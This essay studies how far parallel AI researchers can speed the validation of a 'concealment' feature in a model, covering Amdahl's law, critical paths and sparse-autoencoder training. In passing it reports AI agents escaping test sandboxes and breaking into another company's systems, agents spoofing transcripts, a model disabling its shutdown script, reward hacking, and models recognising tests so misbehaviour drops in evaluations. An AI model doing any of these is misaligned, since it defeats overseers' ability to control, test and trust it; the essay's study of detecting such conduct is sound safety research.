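# Serial steps in interpretability validation: what parallel AI researchers can and cannot speed up

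## What it takes to validate a claim about a model's internals

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internals turn input text into output text. Nobody writes the rules that a large language model follows. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the weights compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal.

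An interpretability claim is a statement about what a model represents or computes internally. Validating it means showing whether it is true and whether it holds in the cases where someone will rely on it. Automated researchers, meaning AI agents that propose hypotheses, write code, run experiments and report results with little human help, can now do much of this work, and a lab can run many of them at once. But adding agents doesn't shorten every step. A serial step has to wait for an earlier one, or takes a minimum time however many agents work on it. A resource-limited step gets shorter with more chips or more human reviewers, but not with more agents.

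### The example claim

Suppose researchers at an AI company notice a feature inside their newest model that seems to be active whenever the model conceals something from the user. They want to use it to trigger an alarm, but first they have to validate the claim that *this feature is active when the model conceals something*.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text, with one long list for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. A feature is a direction in the space of those numbers that seems to represent something recognisable, such as a language or an intention. A dictionary is a learned set of features, usually produced by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few features at a time. In symbols, h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where h is the activation vector, b is a constant, each d is a feature's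 direction, and each f is that feature's strength. Nearly all the f's are zero.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples. It typically computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h and flags the input if the sum exceeds a threshold. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, often by replacing h with h + αd, to see the effect. A negative α pushes against the feature. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in its training or release history. A direction d that corresponds to concealment in one checkpoint is not guaranteed to do so in another.

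"Conceals" also needs a testable definition. A workable one is that the model's activations carry information relevant to the request, and its output withholds or contradicts that information. This excludes ignorance and stories in which a character keeps a secret. On a few transcripts, a feature that responds only to the topic of secrecy would look like it detects concealment. So would a feature that responds to harmful requests, since models often withhold information when answering them. Much of the validation consists of ruling out these alternative explanations.

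*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a finding close to this example. It describes a direction that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the score for a task without doing what its developers wanted. The researchers found the direction by difference in means, subtracting the average activations for one set of examples from those for another, where only one set showed the behaviour. The examples were simple pieces of synthetic code. To check that the direction represented a concept and not an accident of those samples, the researchers looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when a speed test runs. Another described an image-translation program that cheated by hiding information in a nearly imperceptible signal.

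Neither passage is code, so the direction responds to something more general than the examples that produced it. This doesn't show how often the direction fails to activate during real cheating, or whether the model's behaviour depends on it. Goodfire's probes provide some evidence on the first question, since they detected cases that monitors reading the model's written reasoning had missed.

### The steps and what each one waits for

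Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. A company that wants to base a safety decision on a claim about a model's internals also has to obtain the model, convince people outside the project, and keep up with new releases.

| Step | What it gives the concealment claim | What it waits for |
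|---|---|---|
| Get the checkpoint | A model whose activations researchers can record and change | The developer's training run, and permission |
| Obtain a readout of its internals | A measurement of the feature on any text | The checkpoint; for a probe, labelled examples as well |
| Build testbeds with known answers | Cases in which the builders know whether the model conceals something | A definition of concealment; often the checkpoint |
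| Run causal experiments | Evidence that changing the feature changes the behaviour | The readout and the testbeds |
| Have people review the claim | A judgement on the wording and the intended use | The experimental results |
| Replicate it | The same result from other people, data or methods | A claim with settled wording |
| Repeat the work on the next model | A claim about the model now in service | The new checkpoint |

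**Getting the checkpoint** can be an obstacle even for investigators on site. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days on site investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told METR its own researchers could not either. The investigators worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that agents had successfully spoofed parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. A feature inside the model that tracked concealment would have been of obvious interest, but no number of agents could have measured one without access to the model.

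**The readout** comes next, and how long it takes depends heavily on the tool. SAEs need a trained dictionary, which takes a lot of computing on a frontier model, while probes and steering vectors typically need labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to avoid both requirements by reading a model's individual neurons directly. In open-weight models, the neurons they selected were usually better at spotting harmful text than keyword or similarity search, but mostly worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering behaviour with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. A team can therefore get a readout almost as soon as it has the weights, if it accepts some loss of accuracy.

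The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how researchers usually find transcripts with worrying behaviour, pick out the important active features, and reuse them, for instance as probes on other transcripts. But even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. Averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE cuts the number sharply. In Anthropic's comparison, a model acting as judge preferred the averaged features 77% of the time for describing a turn completely, but it could use them to pick out the right turn from ten only 74% of the time, against 95% with per-token features. This tradeoff matters for the concealment claim because the concealed content may occupy a single sentence of a long answer.

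**Testbeds** are models or datasets whose correct explanation is known because someone built it in. Goodfire had plenty of natural cases of reward hacking, which it found in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. Concealment is probably rarer, and it is harder to label because a successful case looks like an ordinary answer. Testbed builders therefore have to create it, for example by training a model (a "model organism") to keep a particular secret. They can write the questions and scoring rules before the checkpoint exists, but they can't retrain a copy of the model until they have it.

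The value of a validation result depends on what the testbed contains. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector scores well on a benchmark of such admissions but fails on strategic deception. Testing a concealment feature only on models that state their secrets in their written reasoning would have the same flaw.

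**Causal experiments** are necessary because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues reported such an experiment on a simple form of concealment in the November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They examined the model's attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, and found that harm-detection features interacted with refusal features in a way that drew attention away from the correct answer. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

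That ties one feature to the withholding, in one model and on one kind of question. To work as an alarm, the feature must also be active when a model holds something back in the many other ways it can. Steering results also need a control that pushes the activations by the same amount along unrelated directions, since any large change to the activations can alter what a model does. The experiment can't start without both a direction to push and a behaviour to score, so the readout and the testbeds must both be ready first.

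**Review** can send researchers back to earlier steps. Sharkey and colleagues write that if a hypothesis fails, researchers must improve either the decomposition or their account of what the components do. A reviewer of the concealment claim might notice that every positive case also involved a harmful request. The team would then need new cases with harmless secrets, new experiments on them and another review. Each such round adds the combined time of its steps to the project.

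Full replication means that other people get the same result. A less demanding version is to test the result with a different method on the same model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. The team then checked its findings with other interpretability techniques and with varied prompts. Such checks protect against errors specific to one tool, but less against an assumption that everyone at the company shares. Outsiders could start replicating a claim before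 review ends, but they risk testing a version whose wording is about to change.

A team can reuse its test questions, code and scoring rules on the next model, but it has to repeat the measurements and establish again that the feature exists and does the same thing.

The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps, and it sets the shortest possible calendar time for the validation. It normally runs from the checkpoint to the readout, the causal experiments, the review and then the replication. The experiments also need testbeds, which add calendar time only if they are ready later than the readout.

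### What interpretability is for now

How much validation a claim needs depends on what someone wants to do with it, and two of the leading teams have changed what they want to do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on specific safety problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still pursue the older goal of reading a network like a computer program in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which studies a one-layer model.

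The DeepMind team's reasons come partly from disappointment with their work on SAEs. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how well the dictionaries rebuilt activations, and came to think that this measure had taught them little about whether the dictionaries were useful. They learned more from testing their prediction that probes built on sparse features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which mostly they did not. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so reading its written reasoning may catch less. Misbehaviour by deployed systems has also created a need for investigations, which often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

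Both teams point to the same kind of work. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate dropped to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, which did not require a full account of the network, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

For the concealment claim, the change means the company only has to show that the feature detects concealment well enough for a stated use, not explain how the model comes to conceal things. The evidence needed depends on the use. An investigation of one incident needs strong causal evidence about that incident, while a monitor needs a low false-alarm rate across enormous volumes of text. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. With one false alarm per thousand, a monitor run on that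 many transcripts would wrongly flag about 480,000.

The feature also has to be compared with simpler alternatives. Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest methods first, and they describe a case in which these were enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, saw that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first, and clarified the prompt. After that, the model always complied. If reading the reasoning catches the same concealment with less effort, the feature adds nothing. To be useful, it has to catch concealment that the written reasoning doesn't reveal, and those cases are the hardest to label.

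Nanda and colleagues hold work on toy models and constructed model organisms to a higher standard, because findings there may be quirks that don't generalise to frontier models. But constructed models are where researchers know the right answer. A validation aimed at near-term use therefore needs to measure errors on artificial cases, then test whether the feature behaves the same way in the actual frontier checkpoint.

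*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that judging interpretability by such scores crowds out understanding, and that text descriptions of activations can describe cognition that did not occur in the model. The objection has some force for an alarm, which will face situations that were not in any test set. A causal account gives at least some reason to expect the feature to keep working in those situations. But the failed prediction about sparse probes suggests that an interpretable feature is not necessarily robust, so a causal account can't replace tests on unfamiliar data.

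The shift also puts a deadline on the work. Researchers can take several years to confirm a general fact about neural networks, but a claim about a concealment feature in one checkpoint is useful while that checkpoint is in service. If validation takes a year, the company may have replaced the model before the alarm is ready.

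## How to calculate the limit on speedup

Suppose a human team would need a year to validate the concealment feature. The time automated researchers could save depends on how the work divides up, and two standard results from parallel computing give an upper limit. Speedup means the calendar time without automated researchers divided by the calendar time with them.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967) responded to computer engineers who expected large gains from connecting many processors to work on one problem. About 40% of the instructions in typical production runs were for data "housekeeping", which apparently had to run in sequence. A specialised machine might reduce that share to half its size, but very probably not to a third. So even if the processors finished everything else instantly, the machine would run only five to seven times as fast as a sequential one.

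Amdahl's paper has no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl’s Law*, wrote out the formula that now carries Amdahl's name in order to criticise it, and the derivation is short. Let the whole job take one worker 1 unit of time. Let p be the share of that time spent on work that many workers could divide among themselves, so that 1 − p is the share they can't divide. With N equally fast workers, the dividable part takes p/N and the rest takes as long as before. Speedup is the old time over the new:

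S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

N is the number of workers divided by the size of the starting team. If five people did the work before, N is 200 for a thousand agents working at human speed. As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p).

If validation takes one researcher 100 days, with 90 spent on experiments that can be divided among agents and 10 on everything else, then p = 0.9. A thousand agents would finish the experiments in 0.09 days, so the whole job would take 10.09 days, a speedup of 9.9. Adding more agents can't shorten the other 10 days, so the speedup can't exceed 10.

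| Dividable share p | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Going from 100 agents to 1,000 saves less than a day at p = 0.9 but nearly doubles the speedup at p = 0.99. When p is close to 1, a small error in p therefore changes the estimated speedup a great deal.

The same arithmetic applies when a tool accelerates one stage of a job, with the stage's acceleration, s, in place of N. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in hardware design, gives the example of a stage that takes 20% of the time. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by 1.235 times, and making it instantaneous would raise that only to 1.25 times.

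### The critical path

Amdahl's law assumes that dividable work can be split into arbitrarily small pieces. But research steps have a minimum length, and many need the result of another step, so two projects with the same p can take very different amounts of calendar time.

Suppose the same 100 days of work include 90 experiments that take a day each. If none depends on any other, a thousand agents can run all 90 on the same day, and the job takes 11 days. If the team runs nine rounds of ten, designing each round from the results of the previous one, the job takes 19 days. If every experiment depends on the one before it, the job takes the full 100 days. The experiments total 90 days of work in all three cases, but the speedups are 9.1, 5.3 and 1 respectively.

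A research plan therefore needs two quantities: the total work W and the length L of the critical path. Calendar time T obeys

T ≥ max(W/N, L)

because N workers can't do more than N days of work in a day, and nobody can start a step before its inputs exist. The greatest possible speedup over one worker is W/L, which is 100/19 or 5.3 for the project with nine rounds.

Brent's theorem, a result about scheduling, gives an upper bound on T. If no worker sits idle while a step is ready to start, T is at most L + (W − L)/N. In the project with nine rounds, ten agents would finish within 27.1 days and a thousand within 19.1. A planner who knows W and L can therefore tell roughly how many agents are worth having, because adding more saves almost nothing once N is several times W/L.

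### Three causes of delay

Steps wait for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

**Dependence on an earlier result** creates the critical path. Agents can sometimes shorten it by starting the likely follow-ups before a result arrives. But if each round has two possible outcomes, preparing for every possibility through nine rounds means running 511 rounds of experiments instead of nine. This approach also works only where someone can list the possible results in advance, and after a surprising result the team has to go back to waiting.

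**A limited resource** creates a queue. If a claim needs 400 hours of expert review and two reviewers have 40 hours a week each, the review takes at least five weeks, however many agents the company runs. Each such resource adds a term to the maximum in the bound on T, equal to the work that needs the resource divided by the amount it can do per day.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's law to AI agents, treating human judgement as the serial share, 1 − p. That seems too strict, since two people can often make different decisions at the same time. In Liang's own model of teams, calendar time grows only with the square root of task size. Human judgement is therefore partly a limited resource that hiring can increase.

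**An outside event** is something the team can't make happen sooner by working harder, such as the release of a checkpoint or the approval of a request. Liang's example is drug development, where clinical trials would take years even if an agent designed the perfect drug in seconds. If the event happens on day E, and the work that has to follow it takes D days, then T is at least E + D. Agents can reduce D by preparing beforehand, but they can't reduce E.

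### Soares's toy model of alignment research

In 2022, the alignment researcher Nate Soares applied the distinction between serial and parallel work to the whole field of AI alignment. He supposed that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 could be divided into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 would consist of four chunks that each take 25 years of serial work, no matter how many people join.

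The four chunks can run in parallel, so the critical path is 25 years and the greatest possible speedup over a single researcher is 40 times. Amdahl's law with p = 0.9 gives a minimum of 100 years, so it can overstate a delay as well as understate it.

Soares argued that if AGI is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer is a disaster even if it completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, because 24 years is not enough for the serial part. Soares directed this argument at researchers who justified advancing AI capabilities by saying their work helped alignment even more.

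The numbers are invented, and Soares said that the real picture was more complicated. The conclusion depends on whether alignment contains chains that long. Soares's evidence was the history of mathematics and physics, where progress has often depended on someone spending years rebuilding the basic concepts, or on a new generation that saw the problem differently. Work closer to observing existing systems is easier to divide. Soares's clearest example of parallel work was a large number of people with good transparency tools studying one artificial mind.

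Validating a claim about one feature is mostly work of that kind, which helps the company with the concealment alarm. But choosing what to measure may have to be done in sequence. One reader replied to Soares that this might be true of finding the best way to interpret transformers, the type of network behind current language models. If reviewers conclude that the dictionary was the wrong tool, the project gains a chain of serial steps whose length nobody can estimate in advance.

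### A ceiling on useful researchers

Soares also observed that talented new alignment researchers tend to pursue their own directions and do little to speed up anyone else's work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) builds a general argument on a similar point. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, notes that a factory with twice the inputs can at least make twice as much of everything, whereas discovering the same thing twice is worth little more than discovering it once. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the problem into useful parts, assign them, and combine the results.

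Trammell calls the tools for doing this "parallelization technology". One example is a system that coordinates teams of agents, and another would be a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to a production line at once. Effective research input is then whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the capacity to use them together. In Amdahl's formula, N becomes min(N, C), where C is the largest number of researchers that current tools can keep usefully busy. If C is 50, a thousand agents give a speedup of 8.5 instead of 9.9 at p = 0.9, and 34 instead of 91 at p = 0.99.

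Standard growth models have no such ceiling. They allow for diminishing returns, but with enough researchers progress can still be as fast as you like. Trammell asks what happens if AI automates research, the number of researchers rises very fast, and C has to keep up. There are three cases:

- If the tools improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ceiling makes no difference and the conventional prediction of explosive progress survives.
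- If the tools improve faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs, progress still explodes, but later.
- If the tools improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell doesn't claim to know which case holds. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same weights and context and can share code and experiment logs. (Copies also tend to share blind spots.) C may therefore rise sharply when AIs take over the research. A higher C still wouldn't shorten a training run, because each computation in it depends on earlier ones. Trammell expects only technological advances such as faster chips to do that.

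Over the few weeks of a single validation, C is roughly what the team's software allows. The three cases matter more for predicting whether validation will get faster from one model generation to the next.

### Substituting plentiful work for scarce work

Using Amdahl's law means assuming that the job still needs the same amount of each kind of work after some of that work gets faster. But a team whose experiments take almost no time or effort might run more of them and need less work from its people.

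METR (2026) allowed for this when estimating how much AI speeds up researchers at Anthropic. One of its models is the Cobb-Douglas production function from economics, Y = qₙ^β · qₒ^(1−β), where Y is research output, qₙ is the quantity of code, qₒ is the quantity of everything else, and β is the share of time spent on coding. If coding becomes s times faster and nothing else improves, output rises by a factor of s^β, which has no upper limit as s grows. With β = 0.9 and s = 1,000, this factor is about 500, compared with 9.9 under Amdahl's law.

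METR also considers a more general function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If researchers can shift their time between the two kinds of work, the speedup comes out as

S = ((1 − p) + p·s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law, with s in place of N. As σ approaches 1, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas result. At σ = 0.5, with p = 0.9 and s = 1,000, the speedup is 61 and the limit is 100. So a modest disagreement about σ can affect the result more than all the other inputs.

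For validation, σ probably differs a lot between steps. Extra control experiments might let a reviewer decide faster. But experiments on an old checkpoint can't substitute for measuring the new one, however many are run. And if company policy requires two named people to approve the claim, that rule makes σ zero for that step. It makes more sense to choose σ for each step than to use one value for the whole project.

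A different kind of substitution came up in the dispute over *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of how AI might automate its own development. In the forecast, AI speeds up this work 25-fold once it surpasses the best human researchers, and eventually 2,000-fold. Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that speedups this large are possible only if nearly every detail of the process gets faster. The forecasters had anticipated this objection by imagining an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no faster at implementing them. If implementation takes half of researchers' time, accelerating everything else can at most double their speed. But a team that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them, so it can exceed that limit.

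In the formula, this multiplies the whole denominator by q, the fraction of the original work that is still necessary. Newman replied that AI development involves too many different activities for good choices to make up for every bottleneck, and that AI would probably acquire this skill late. In the concealment project, q falls if an agent notices before the first review that every positive case involved a harmful request. That saves a round of experiments and review, which shortens the critical path in a way that adding agents wouldn't.

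### When the shares of time change

The value of p describes the job before agents are added. Once a thousand agents have done the parallel work at p = 0.9, the remaining tenth of the original job takes up 99% of the new calendar time, so the team will naturally look there for its next gain. If agents learn to do most of that remainder in parallel and p rises to 0.99, the limit rises from 10 to 100. *Between Spark and Silicon* likewise warns that the formula is a reason to doubt extrapolations from one fast stage, but not a reason to doubt large gains from AI in general.

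Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion for the economy as a whole. In their model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. This is a serious objection to using today's p to forecast the next decade, but it is less useful to a team that has to finish a validation this spring with the agents it has.

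Gustafson's objection was that the size of the job changes too. At Sandia National Laboratories, three physics programs with serial shares of 0.4–0.8% achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's law would have predicted roughly 110 to 200. The difference arose because the researchers gave the larger machine a larger problem. The parallel part grew with the number of processors, while the serial part, such as loading the program, stayed about the same. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, then

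Scaled speedup = N + (1 − N)s′

With a thousand agents and s′ = 0.1, a team can do 900 times as much work in the same calendar time. For the concealment feature, this could mean measuring the false-alarm rate on millions of transcripts instead of thousands. The extra evidence is well worth having, but the validation still ends on the same date, so the added agents would not help a team finish before the company replaces the model.

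Gustafson also relied on the serial part staying constant as the problem grew. Liang instead assumes that human checking grows with the amount that agents produce. In one of Liang's simulations, where 30% of the decisions in a task were new to the agent, people spent 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort needed to specify a new decision. A more capable agent that corrected most of its own errors reduced this to 0.36, but a task twice as large still took twice the human effort. The simulations only show what follows from Liang's assumptions. Liang accepts that automatic tests could remove much of the checking, so the extra experiments take the least human effort where a program can check whether they went right.

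### Agents that think faster

N is the number of workers, all thinking at the original speed, but automated researchers may be faster as well as more numerous. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, models a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast.

Faster thinking shortens steps that extra agents can't. To include it, split the undividable share 1 − p into thinking, c, and waiting, w. If agents think v times as fast, and the dividable work also consists of thinking, then

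S = 1 / (w + c/v + p/(Nv))

With p = 0.9, a thousand agents and v = 30, the speedup is about 300 if the tenth of the work that can't be divided is all thinking. It drops to 44 if a fifth of that tenth is waiting, and back to 10 if all of it is.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made this point in reply to Newman, who had imagined 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work of AI development. If AI doesn't help with ten of them, those ten make up at least 1% of the work, and the speedup can't exceed 100. Greenblatt answered that AIs only as good as people at the ten activities, but 30 times faster, would raise the limit to 3,000. Newman responded that speed is worth little where AIs are incompetent. Many fast agents that choose experiments badly might still need a person to choose, in which case v is 1 for that activity.

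Both of them thought compute could be a real constraint. Greenblatt thought that once AIs match people at everything, an argument for a low limit has to rest on compute, not on tasks that are hard to automate. At 30 times human speed, Soares's 25-year chunks of conceptual work would take ten months, if agents could do such work at all, but a training run would take as long as before.

### Measuring the serial share

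Much of the dispute depended on quantities that nobody had measured. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each of the forecast's milestones, because the forecasters had defined a "superhuman AI researcher" broadly enough to cover any activity that would otherwise be a bottleneck. The disagreement then moved to how long it would take to build such a system, and whether it could deliver the predicted speedups with fairly fixed supplies of compute, data and human experts. Newman also knew of no complete public list of the activities involved in producing a new model, and without one, nobody can add up the share of time each activity takes.

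AI companies' productivity figures can't be used directly as the speedup of a whole project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) discusses Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. On one reading, the model is worth as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Even on that reading, the estimate covers only labour. If labour takes up half of a project's calendar time, making it four times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.6.

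The "slow corporations" thought experiment, from 2025, tries to do without such data. It compares three imaginary AI companies that each get 10 million chip-years of computing:

| Company | Researchers | Time for research |
|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800, of middling ability | 1 week |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000, all world-class | 50 years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. The argument starts from the intuition that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. If having slower, fewer and weaker researchers slows a company's progress by a factor of ten, then the opposite change should speed it up by at least about as much. The proposer's best guess was a factor of 20.

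Under Amdahl's law, speeding up thought by some factor doesn't shorten a job as much as slowing it by the same factor lengthens the job. Suppose that only the fiftyfold difference in thinking speed matters, and that slowing thought by a factor of 50 makes a job take ten times as long. Thinking must have taken about 18% of the original time. Making it 50 times faster can't save more than that 18%, so the speedup is only 1.2. Under Cobb-Douglas the effects are symmetric, because a factor of 50 in either direction changes output by a factor of 50^β. The result of the thought experiment therefore depends on how easily thinking can substitute for other inputs.

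History offers some support for substitution, because AI research kept advancing while its compute grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years. Critics replied that the field had adapted to this gradually, and that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. One harsh penalty for such duplication counts N workers as only N^0.4. A thousand agents then count as 16, and the speedup falls from 9.9 to 6.4. The comparison also excludes experiments with a minimum running time, so it can't show how long a validation would wait for chips to finish a run or for a new checkpoint.

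A team planning a validation can get better evidence by timing a pilot. Solving Amdahl's law for the serial share gives

1 − p = (1/S − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

If ten agents finish the pilot four times as fast as one, the serial share is 17% and the limit on speedup is 6. The team can then repeat the pilot with 100 agents. If the speedup is only 5, the estimated serial share rises to 19%. Under Amdahl's law it should have stayed the same, so something else is slowing the agents, such as coordination, a chain of dependent steps or a queue for chips.

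Trammell suggests a similar experiment on a larger scale. Researchers would give ever larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and see at what point extra agents mostly duplicate work. A pilot for a validation has to include the human review and the queue for chips, because a pilot that only involved writing analysis code could easily lead to an estimate of the serial share near zero.

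## Training a dictionary on a frontier model

An SAE learns to rebuild the activations of one model, so the company can't train a dictionary for its new model until the checkpoint exists. After that, the wait depends mostly on how many chips the team has and how well its code uses them. Anthropic and OpenAI described SAEs for production models in 2024, and later work follows roughly the same procedure.

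### The procedure

The team starts by choosing a layer. SAEs usually read the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds its results to. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, which they thought was late enough to contain many features but early enough that the activations weren't yet specialised in predicting the next token. Nobody knows beforehand which layer represents concealment best, so a careful team would try several.

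The training text also matters. Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages, which they note may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. To learn a feature for concealment in long answers, an SAE probably needs activations from long answers.

The team then runs the model over the text and records the activation vector h for every token. If the team stores the activations, it can use one pass through the model to train SAEs of different sizes and designs. Feeding the activations straight into training saves disk space, but then the team has to run the text through the model again for every new training run.

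An SAE's decoder rebuilds the activation vector as the weighted sum of features, ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, and its encoder calculates the strengths. Templeton and colleagues used the encoder

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + cᵢ)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the w's, c's, d's and b to reduce the average value of

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is a penalty that pushes most of the f's to zero, and λ sets its weight. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the f's and lengthening the d's without changing ĥ. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest f's for each token, a design called TopK. This lets the team choose the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ by trial and error.

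After training, the team checks how much of the activations the SAE can rebuild. Anthropic's SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 features active per token. Such percentages can make an SAE look better than it is. OpenAI's largest SAE scored 98.2% on one common measure, but when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the rebuilt ones, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. If the concealment signal is in the part that the SAE fails to rebuild, researchers won't find it by looking through the features.

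The team also counts dead features, which have stopped activating. Anthropic and OpenAI both tested for this over 10 million tokens. In Anthropic's SAEs, the share of dead features rose from 2% at 1 million features to 65% at 34 million, which left about 12 million in use. OpenAI reduced the share to 7% at 16 million features by initializing the encoder and decoder in matching directions and adding a loss term that trains dead features on the remaining error.

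Labelling the features suits agents well, because an agent can describe one feature without waiting for the others' labels. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate, on a scale from 0 to 3, how well a feature's description fitted the text that activated it. Labels can still be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every "stop" can score well if the scoring mostly checks cases where the feature is active.

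### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters. It wanted one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which came to about 33 terabytes after compression. The time this takes is the number of tokens divided by the rate at which the model reads them:

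| Tokens per second | 3 billion tokens | 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 347 days | 12.7 years |
| 30,000 | 28 hours | 15 days |
| 140,000 | 6 hours | 3.3 days |

The slowest rate is Goodfire's example of a naive approach. The fastest is the rate Goodfire achieved with ten machines of eight GPUs each, at 14,000 tokens per second per machine. The middle rate is only an illustration, and a little over two of these machines would reach it. OpenAI's 2024 run on GPT-4 used 40 billion tokens.

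Most of the improvement came from engineering. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running language models efficiently, to copy activations off the GPUs in the background while the model kept processing text. A simpler approach on the same ten machines would have taken nearly a week, so the better code made the job more than 20 times faster. Agents can write and test this kind of code and can save a lot of time at this step.

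Goodfire also saved time by running the model only on existing text. A model can process many tokens of a text it is given at once, but it has to generate new text one token at a time. To collect activations from the model's own answers, the team would first have to generate those answers. It could generate many in parallel, but each would still take a minimum time.

Once the code is efficient, only more chips make collection much faster. The texts can be processed independently, so going from ten machines to twenty would cut the time from six hours to about three, while a thousand agents sharing the original ten would still need six. Recording several layers in the same pass requires little extra computation by the model, but each additional layer needs another 33 terabytes of storage.

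### How the cost grows with the dictionary

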